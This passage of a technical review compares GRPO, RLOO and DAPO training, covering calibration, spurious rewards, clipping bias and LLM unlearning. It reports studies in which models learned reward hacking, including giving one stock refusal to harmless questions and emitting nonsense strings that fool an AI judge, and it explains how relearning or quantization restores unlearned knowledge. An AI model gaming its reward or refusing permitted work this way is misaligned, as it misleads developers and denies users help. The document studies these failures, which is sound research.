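The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, which was better than both GRPO runs with the division. In the first row, the GRPO run gave 121 invalid answers in 3,188 forecasts, and the run without the division gave 3. Invalid answers are scored as the worst possible forecast, so this difference accounts for about half the gap in Brier score. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs, and removing the division still improved both scores significantly under either reward.

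Accuracy again revealed little, since how often the model's favorite outcome happened did not differ significantly within either pair of runs. The division mostly harmed how well the stated probabilities matched actual frequencies, and the models trained with it were too confident. The significance tests account for variation between test questions but not between training runs. However, the results were similar under both rewards, which makes a chance result less likely.

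### When a model predicts its own success

Hathidara's agents forecast whether they would complete their task. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from recorded episodes on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The reward encouraged higher confidence in successful episodes than in failed ones and added a small bonus for avoiding extreme values. GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, and RLOO reached 0.801 and 0.876. PPO scored 0.500 because the model never learned to state its confidence in a readable format, which Hathidara attributes to an untrained critic.

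The gap between GRPO and RLOO is larger than the variation between runs. Without the division, the two algorithms would follow the same average gradient up to a constant factor, so the division is a plausible cause, especially since every response in a group shared one recorded outcome. But Hathidara didn't test GRPO without it. The reward depended mainly on the order of the confidence values and was not a proper scoring rule, so these runs don't show which algorithm gives better-calibrated probabilities.

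Many models instead state their confidence in an answer they have just given. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training them to do this typically uses GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. One reward used for this gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The bias should be weaker here because, when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same divisor applies to both, so gains and penalties keep their proportions.

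But the problem returns when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. If the stated confidence is near 0.9, the same small differences in confidence produce rewards nine times as spread out in an all-wrong group as in an all-right one. GRPO scales the rewards in both groups to the same spread, so the penalties for confidence in wrong answers lose eight-ninths of their weight relative to the gains for confidence in right ones.

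Overconfidence after GRPO training can also come from the objective. A reward based only on whether an answer is correct does not encourage a model to express doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO with such a reward raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while its calibration got worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models overconfident.

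*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proves that comparing responses only by such rewards does not reliably optimize calibration. Removing the division would not add an incentive for calibration. To attribute a model's overconfidence to normalization, a developer would need a reward that favors calibrated probabilities and a matching run without the division, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

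### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some developers reward variety by giving a response a bonus for differing from the others in its group. Gao and colleagues show that this breaks the condition that a baseline be independent of the response being scored, because each response changes the other responses' rewards, which GRPO and RLOO use to compute the baseline. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, so it cancels when the algorithm compares them.

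In a controlled test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among four options with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of the group that chose differently. Gao and colleagues calculated how often the model would choose the best option at the point where the average update is zero, and compared this resting point with trained models:

| Group size | Without division, predicted | GRPO, predicted | GRPO, trained |
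|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not tested |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | Not tested |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The trained models ended within 0.01 of the predictions. With four responses, the division moved the resting point by 0.19 and made the model less concentrated on one answer, the opposite of its effect on forecasts. With six responses, it made almost no difference. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the policy with the highest average reward would choose the best option 54% of the time, so the division happened to bring the model closer to the optimum in two of the four cases.

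Their next experiment is closer to forecasting. The model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward favored matching the real distribution of answers and penalized repeating another response in the group. The table shows the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training. Team-GRPO, Gao and colleagues' correction, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward.

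| Group size | GRPO | GRPO without division | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.181 | 0.074 |

With two responses per question, GRPO gave the majority answer almost every time, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO kept Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts calibrated, but it would have the same problem because it averages the same distorted rewards into its baseline.

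## GRPO, RLOO and DAPO trained on an exploitable reward

Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting reward was highest for the honest answer, so the overconfidence came from the algorithm. When the reward is flawed, an algorithm that raises it more effectively can do more damage. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on a deliberately exploitable reward. They concluded that GRPO is the safest choice when developers are unsure whether a reward is reliable.

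### A reward for one refusal phrase

The models were 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Their task was to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 18,000 example responses and used the fine-tuned version as the baseline.

The reward did not depend on whether a question was harmless. It gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and −1 for most other responses. A response that contained "sorry" or "cannot" without the full sentence scored 1 point. Responses also lost half a point for every five words beyond the first 15, so an ordinary 100-word answer scored −9.5. The best policy under this reward is to give the same refusal to every question.

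A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses to 500 test questions. It received each question with its image, a risk label and a reference response. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge classified as hacking, such as needless refusals and stock phrases. Correct refusals of risky questions don't count. The judge also scored the baseline's response and the trained model's response from 0 to 10, and the worse rate is the share of questions on which the trained model scored lower.

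### Hacking rates by algorithm and model size

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, and RLOO's was between 67% and 68%. DAPO's rate fell as models got larger, from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion. DAPO hacked about as often as RLOO on the smallest model and slightly less often than GRPO on the largest.

All three algorithms often made responses to harmless questions worse than they were before training. RLOO did so on 79.5% of these questions at the smallest model size and 86.1% at the largest, while DAPO did so on 78.2% and 73.9%. Across all questions, GRPO made 62% to 75% of responses worse, and RLOO made 62% to 85% worse.

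With 500 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two hacking rates is about 3 percentage points. The gap between GRPO and RLOO is much larger, at least 14 points. DAPO's lead over GRPO on the largest model is between 2.5 and 7.5 points, so it could be noise. The standard error only accounts for variation from the choice of test questions. Yao and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

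### Differences between the runs

All the runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, groups of eight responses, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and two passes over 500 training questions. The DAPO run seems to have left out most of DAPO's techniques, since the paper lists only DAPO's method of averaging the loss and a clip range of 0.2. The *DAPO* documentation page for Swift, the training library that Yao and colleagues used, gives separate settings for the higher clip limit of 0.28, replacing uninformative prompts and handling overlong responses. Another library, TRL, doesn't support the replacement step, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

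Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to its "decoupled clipping", but a single clip range of 0.2 would not set separate upper and lower limits. If they changed nothing else, the run was GRPO with a different way of averaging over tokens.

DAPO's average could matter because the rewarded sentence, a refusal, is short. Suppose the refusal takes 10 tokens and an ordinary answer takes 100. GRPO divides by length, so each token of the refusal counts ten times as much as a token of the answer. DAPO's average removes this advantage, which should slow the spread of the refusal. This fits the results on the largest model but not on the smallest, where DAPO gained reward faster than GRPO.

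The KL penalty also worked differently. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* explains that RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. GRPO therefore divides the reward by $\sigma$ but leaves the penalty alone:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\nabla J_R-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\nabla J_R-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

The effective coefficient is $\beta\sigma$. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the others earn −1, $\sigma$ is 1.98, so the same $\beta$ restrains GRPO about twice as strongly as RLOO. The runs therefore differed somewhat in their objectives as well as their algorithms.

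### Does normalization dilute an extreme reward?

According to Yao and colleagues, GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on efficiently and so speeds up the collapse into a single phrase. The same group of eight shows what they mean:

| Algorithm | Rewarded refusal | Each other response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| RLOO | 6.00 | −0.86 |

RLOO's advantages are 2.3 times as large, but the two rows are proportional, as in the background section's example. Yao and colleagues don't name their weight-update rule. If they used Adam, it would have canceled most of a constant difference like this one. A gradient much larger than the recent average can still cause a large step, but only until the average catches up.

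The difference in size also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing the reward and the KL coefficient by six would leave RLOO's objective unchanged, but RLOO's advantage for the refusal would fall to 1 while GRPO's stayed at 2.65. Normalization doesn't always slow learning, either. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, studied rewards of 0 and 1, for which dividing by $\sigma$ makes updates larger. They prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO has a better bound on its convergence rate than the same method without normalization. In their mathematics experiments, normalization helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made no significant difference at 7 billion.

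Adam can't cancel differences in how the algorithms weight groups within a batch. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with one rewarded refusal gets 66% as much weight as a group with four under GRPO, but only 44% under RLOO. GRPO's normalization thus gives a rare exploit more relative weight than RLOO does.

Other refusals earn 1 point. If one of these is the best response in a group and the other seven earn −1, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as it gives the exact sentence, while RLOO gives it 2, a third of what it gives the exact sentence. GRPO may therefore converge more slowly on the exact wording. But the judge counts needless refusals as hacking whatever their wording, so slower convergence can't easily explain GRPO's lower hacking rate.

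*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides evidence that normalization can promote rare exploits. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with another language model judging the answers. Some judges accepted nonsense such as a single "{" as correct. The researchers first taught the model to produce such strings occasionally, then ran 12 matched pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

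On hard problems, the more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, and an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage that it got on easy problems. Most of this ratio comes from subtracting the mean, since it would still be about 2.2 without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO subtracts a similar baseline, so it would probably favor exploits on hard problems too, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

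### Less hacking or slower learning?

A simpler explanation for Yao and colleagues' results is that GRPO had learned less by the time training stopped. On the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The reward function rewarded little except short refusals, so hacking increased more slowly when the reward did, and a run with a learning rate of zero would have looked safest by this measure.

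The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the exploit indefinitely under any of the algorithms. Suppose the starting model gives the rewarded sentence once in a million responses. A model that always gave it would have a KL divergence of about 14 from the starting model, and so a penalty of $14\times0.04\approx0.55$. In the simplified reward, the sentence earns 6 points more than an ordinary answer. Under GRPO's normalization, the gap in advantage is at least 2. Both gaps are much larger than the penalty, so longer training should lead to near-total collapse with GRPO as well. The ranking would then be an effect of finite training time, which is route two from the background section.

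The hacking rates for RLOO, and for DAPO on the smallest model, are all between 67% and 68%, which may be a ceiling. A model that refuses everything has a hacking rate roughly equal to the share of harmless questions in the test, because its refusals of risky questions are correct. If about two-thirds of the questions were harmless, these runs had already collapsed into refusing everything, while the GRPO runs had not. GRPO's rate fits this explanation less well because it was nearly the same at every model size, and one might expect models of different sizes to be at different stages when training stopped.

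Comparing the runs at equal reward would help, because runs with equal reward can still differ in hacking. For example, if a third of the questions are risky, two models could each refuse a third of all questions with the rewarded sentence. One might refuse exactly the risky questions and have a hacking rate of zero, while the other refuses only harmless ones and has a rate of at least 33%. Both would earn the same reward, because the reward doesn't depend on risk, and the algorithm could influence which model training produces. A comparison at equal distance from the starting model would also account for the different KL penalties. Yao and colleagues report neither comparison, so it's unclear whether their ranking would hold.

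*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty. In theory, this should affect the best policy in the same way as weakening the penalty. The two methods scored similarly on the learned reward model, but the runs with replacements had a significantly higher true reward.

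One learning rate and an unknown number of seeds are a weak basis for any ranking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and measured when at least half of the responses first exploited a loophole. This point varied with the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the problems, and also between runs with identical settings. They then ranked eight setups by when hacking took over, using five runs of each. The correlation between that ranking and one based on five further runs of each setup was only 0.67.

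### Hacking under other algorithms and rewards

A broader comparison doesn't give a fixed ranking either. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four base models on a learned reward for helpfulness. They used PPO, GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a critic but doesn't clip its policy updates. They counted it as hacking when the reward rose but the win rate didn't. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate AI judge preferred the trained model to its starting point.

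| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Gradual hacking | Hacking, then win rate falls to 40% | Slight divergence late in training |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then win rate falls to 0% | Hacking, then win rate falls to 0% | Slight hacking late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | No clear hacking | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No sustained hacking | No sustained hacking | No sustained hacking |

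GRPO looks safer than A2C on the Gemma models but less safe on Llama. The learning rate may explain this reversal, because Fu and colleagues set it separately for each algorithm and model. GRPO's rate was 20 times A2C's on Llama but only twice A2C's on the larger Gemma model.

On the smaller Gemma model, the problem is instead that the GRPO run may have ended too early to show hacking. It covered only about 8,600 training examples, while PPO began to hack after about 10,000 and A2C after about 15,000. GRPO's learning rate was nearly seven times A2C's, though, which makes its stability more impressive.

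Fu and colleagues also tried a reward that levels off at high scores. It prevented the collapses under PPO and A2C, and they attribute this to more stable critics. On Llama with GRPO, it reduced the decline but did not stop it, and the final win rate was about 62%.

Two studies that compared GRPO with DAPO favor DAPO. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write search programs, and both algorithms peaked at a score of about 0.81 on online-shopping data. GRPO's performance later dropped sharply as the model found degenerate programs that exploited the reward, while DAPO's remained stable. On email data, both algorithms were stable. The more plausible of the paper's two explanations for DAPO's stability is that replacing uninformative prompts keeps responses varied. The other is that DAPO's clipping limits increases in probability, but DAPO's higher upper limit allows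 larger increases than GRPO's.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO produced short answers, sometimes without reasoning, when the KL coefficient was small. DAPO's averaging over tokens and a larger reward for the required format each reduced the problem. A preference for short responses would also favor the refusal that Yao and colleagues rewarded, but in their experiment DAPO led to less reward hacking than GRPO only on the largest model and perhaps the middle one.

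Other experiments found hacking under every algorithm they used. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that models learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), hacking increased under both GRPO and plain SGD. Under SGD, the share of hacking rose from 5% to 100% and accuracy fell from 93% to zero. A stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting behavior, but in a setting where training had been suppressing the hack, it prevented that suppression and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

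### The effect of a better reward

Yao and colleagues also varied the reward while training only with GRPO. This experiment used a different dataset and included a 32-billion-parameter model. Its simplest reward, called outcome-only, depended mainly on whether the model refused. Refusing earned 6 points more than answering on risky questions, and answering earned 3 points more than refusing on harmless ones. A model that can't tell whether a question is risky therefore maximizes its expected reward by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of risk to be above one-third.

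The answer-aware reward added up to 3 points for using words from a reference response, which made generic refusals of harmless questions less attractive. A further version also rewarded mentions of objects in the image. The table gives hacking rates on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
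| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward lowered hacking by about 17 points on the two smallest models and by 5 to 6 points on the larger ones. Rewarding image keywords raised hacking again at every model size, because a model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without using them in its answer. In a separate test on questions about charts, a strong AI judge checked whether answers relied on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

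The gap between RLOO and GRPO is 14 to 20 points, about as large as the benefit of the answer-aware reward on small models and larger than its benefit at 8 billion parameters. But this gap was measured with a reward that almost always favors refusal, so it is weak evidence of how much the algorithms would differ under a more realistic reward.

A better reward can also improve response quality, whereas slower learning alone would delay any improvement along with the hacking. With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose above the baseline at every size, although 26% to 42% of individual responses still got worse. Yao and colleagues did not train with RLOO or DAPO on this reward, so their results don't show whether GRPO would still be the better choice.

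## Clipping and training on random rewards

Unlike Yao and colleagues' reward, which always favored the same sentence, a random reward gives each response 1 point or none by chance, whatever the response contains. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so if separate runs change in the same direction, the objective can't be the reason. Random rewards are therefore a good way to test what the rest of training contributes, including the algorithm and the starting model.

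Without clipping, the average gradient under a random reward is zero. GRPO's advantages average zero and don't depend on the content of a response, so on average they push each sampled token's probability up as strongly as down, and the policy drifts at random. Clipping can make the upward and downward pushes unequal on average.

### How the clip limits treat likely and rare tokens

Suppose that positive and negative advantages are equally common and equally large. The effect of clipping on a token then depends on how far its probability has already moved since the model wrote the batch:

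| New probability divided by old | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | No update | Lowers the token | Downward |
| Between the limits | Raises the token | Lowers the token | None |
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Raises the token | No update | Upward |

Outside the limits, the remaining updates pull the token back toward its old probability. The limits are proportional to that probability, so they affect rare tokens much more than likely ones. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The likely token can cross only its lower limit, 0.68, because its upper limit is 1.02. The rare token crosses a limit if its probability falls below 0.12 or rises above 0.18.

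Now suppose that the first step on a batch moves 0.05 of probability from one token to the other. With advantages of +1 and −1, the next step has this average effect on the rare token's score, the adjustable number that sets its probability:

| Likely token | Rare token | Updates that still count for the rare token | Average push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Negative only | −0.080 |
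| 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive only | +0.045 |

The push is stronger after the rare token's probability has risen, because the token's gradient grows with its probability. If rises and falls are equally common, the rare token loses probability on average and the likely token gains it. This can't happen in runs that take only one step per batch, where clipping has no effect.

### Large gains from a reward with no information

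Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. They took eight gradient steps per batch, with a clip limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Five different rewards all raised its score:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
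|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards without useful information almost never helped Llama and OLMo2 models, and some of these models got worse. Shao and colleagues traced the difference to habits that the models had before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to work through problems in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

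That shift explains only part of the gain. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, the model would have reached about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points instead of 21. Other behaviors probably changed too. For example, rewarding the model only for avoiding repetition also raised its score.

To test whether clipping was responsible, the researchers removed its effect in three ways. They deleted it from the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. With clipping, random rewards improved accuracy consistently across seeds. Without it, accuracy did not meaningfully improve on average, though some runs with the clipping code deleted reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates in total, so clipping was not the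 only difference.

The original 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They got different results with the same model, the same data and nearly the same settings. Some runs with clipping got worse, while runs without it often improved. Tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.1, with six runs at each setting, made little difference. Some runs failed, and the successful ones all reached about 70%.

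The prompt may account for some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, and they state that Shao and colleagues did not do this in the earlier study. But Shao and colleagues describe using the model's default prompt, which includes that instruction.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much clipping changes the quantity that GRPO maximizes, relative to its size before clipping. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens in their runs, or roughly four tokens in a response of 4,096. At their settings, the quantity before clipping is at least 17 times as large as the change from clipping, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

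However, the comparison does not rule out a bias. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, so its size measures noise, while even a small bias can accumulate over many updates. If the noise in each update were 17 times the bias and independent between updates, the total bias would match the total noise after about $17^2\approx290$ updates, or 36 batches of eight steps. The true ratio may be much higher than 17, which would require more updates.

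Their other theorems concern entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 0.69, an 85 to 15 split has an entropy of 0.42, and certainty has an entropy of zero. Chen and colleagues prove that random rewards can change entropy even without clipping. With two choices, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if its probability is higher. For example, suppose noise is equally likely to move a probability of 0.95 down to 0.92 or up to 0.97, which are equal steps in log-odds. Entropy then rises from 0.199 to an average of 0.208. A policy's properties can therefore change on average even when the average gradient is zero.

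Chen and colleagues also prove that clipping can add downward pressure on entropy. In their experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which fits both results. Accuracy could improve in either case. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on harder problems, its entropy fell but its accuracy didn't improve. They conclude that clipping controls entropy but that lower entropy doesn't reliably improve performance.

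Their own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct responses by an average of $n(G-n)/G$, before division by the standard deviation. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve, because the loss equals all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses. On average, random rewards therefore don't favor correct responses.

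### Separate effects of the upper and lower limits

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the upper limit (clip-high) and the lower limit (clip-low) separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved, for a simplified policy, that clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it if one token has nearly all the probability. As in the two-token example, the dominant token stays within the limits and the rare ones cross them.

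Language models often meet this condition. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps. As a control, Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Its entropy varied by about 0.00005 throughout training, even with much tighter clipping limits. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the clipping rule.

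Their most direct test used the 3-billion-parameter model with real rewards and AdamW. After one shared update, they made four copies of the entire training state and gave each copy the same second update, except for the clipping limits. This changes one part of the algorithm and holds everything else fixed, including the random numbers. The table shows the average effect on entropy, in thousandths, over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch:

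| Change | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on clip-low | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Turn on clip-high | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Turning on both clipping limits lowers entropy by 0.00094 in a single update, because clip-high has the larger effect. In longer runs with random rewards and equal limits, entropy fell in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo2 models. A weak KL penalty did not change the direction of either effect.

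Llama and OLMo2 models also lose entropy when trained on random rewards, but their accuracy rarely improves, so losing entropy isn't enough to improve a model. This fits part of Shao and colleagues' account, in which clipping strengthens a model's existing tendencies and the result depends on whether those tendencies help. The comparison doesn't show whether clipping caused the gains in Qwen2.5-Math.

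### Contamination, prompts and repeated runs

Some of the apparent gain may come from benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test problems, or close copies of them, before the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and deliberately wrong rewards with GRPO. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that Qwen's mathematics models were substantially contaminated with MATH-500 problems, and that random rewards may mostly have reinforced memorized solutions. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), regards contamination as a major reason the debate has lasted.

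Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME are consistent with this. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 competition by 10.2 points, but gains from uninformative rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 competition, which took place after the model's release. They suggest instead that the 2025 problems were less like the model's training data. The two explanations are hard to separate because either would lead to smaller gains on unfamiliar problems.

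*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and attributes the gains to particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model could also start answering a question correctly because it makes fewer careless errors.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation because random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. But their paper is inconsistent about whether this is a clean control. In one passage they describe both the original Llama model and the stronger model as contaminated on MATH-500, and in another they call the Llama family uncontaminated.

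Much of the reported gain from random rewards may also reflect a low starting score under one prompt. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim training improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it beats the untrained model given a standard prompt with worked examples.

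Repeated runs also show that a single result can be misleading. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints from different stages of a model's development, with eight random-reward runs and two correct-reward runs at each. Across 12 of these checkpoints, the score rose in 28 random-reward runs, fell in 59 and stayed the same in 9. At one checkpoint six of the eight runs improved, and at another all eight got worse. None of these patterns was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With correct rewards, both runs improved at every checkpoint except the earliest.

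These results come from a different model, so they do not contradict a consistent gain in Qwen2.5-Math. They suggest that comparing training with and without clipping requires many seeds, since chance alone can produce several improvements in a row. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards as controls.

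### What lower entropy could mean for safety

Ordinary training also contains updates that are close to random. A reward for correct answers may carry almost no information about whether a model flatters its users, so chance would largely determine how each batch changes the amount of flattery. If clipping also favors likely tokens in this case, it could push a model further toward what it already usually does, until it flatters users almost always or never. This is an inference, because these studies measured math performance and token entropy, not harmful behaviors such as flattery.

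The closest evidence concerns reasoning habits. Before training, one OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its responses, although it was correct only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Shao and colleagues found that training on correct answers or the model's most common answers reduced this habit, while random rewards did not. They did not show that clipping made the habit stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training on verifiable rewards changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding makes it plausible that tendencies from earlier training survive, but it is not direct evidence about harmful ones.

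A narrower policy could also be harder to test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response 1% of the time. A tester who samples 100 responses has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If training reduces the rate to 0.1%, the model is safer on average, but the tester's chance falls to 10%, and a million responses in deployment would still include about 1,000 dangerous ones. For prompts where the dangerous response is already the most likely one, lower entropy would instead make it more common and easier to find.

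Park and colleagues measured something similar in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with real rewards and sampled 32 answers to each problem from four benchmarks. These are averages over three runs:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Clip-high only | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| Clip-low only | 38.2% | 58.5% |

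Removing clip-high barely changed average accuracy, but the share of problems the model solved at least once rose by 5 percentage points. That difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it's suggestive but not conclusive. If the same holds for harmful behavior, two models could have equal average safety scores while one shows a wider range of failures under repeated sampling. None of these studies tested this. Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety in behavior, because a model can phrase the same harmful advice in many ways.

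DAPO's higher upper limit weakens clip-high, so it should preserve more entropy than GRPO's usual setting, though Yao and colleagues' DAPO run apparently didn't use the higher limit. An informative reward can also outweigh the bias from clipping. In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting tests, clipping left calibration intact. The risk is therefore probably greatest for behaviors that the reward barely measures, in runs with many steps per batch and little or no KL penalty.

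## Weight-update rules: the case of unlearning

The comparisons so far have mostly been between algorithms, not weight-update rules. Researchers have studied the rule's effect on safety most directly in unlearning, where developers train a finished model to forget specific knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous biology. Unlearning usually trains on fixed texts instead of sampled responses, so it involves no advantage estimates or critics.

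The usual objective adds two losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta)+w\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted texts. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises if the model gets worse at texts it should still know, and $w$ sets the balance. A simple forget loss, used in a method called GradDiff, is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead uses the ratio $r$ of a text's current probability to its probability under the original model:

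$$\ell_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

The push against a text fades as $r$ approaches zero, which makes NPO less likely than GradDiff to wreck the rest of the model.

### How unlearning comes undone

Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Relearning, which means fine-tuning the model on a few of the forgotten texts, can quickly bring the rest back. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, can also restore the knowledge without any new training.

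Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain why. Quantization to $N$ bits rounds each weight in a block to a multiple of

$$s=\frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 0.8, the quantization step $s$ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning lowers one weight from 0.512 to 0.505, the two values round to different numbers at 8 bits, but at 4 bits both become 0.5 and the change disappears. If this happens to most weights, the quantized model is almost the same as a quantized copy of the original and still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

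Such small changes are typical, because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. Abitante and colleagues kept the same losses but trained only small added matrices, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA allows a learning rate at least ten times as high, so the changes are large enough to survive rounding. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model rounded to 4 bits, the score for retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1.

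### From second-order to zeroth-order updates

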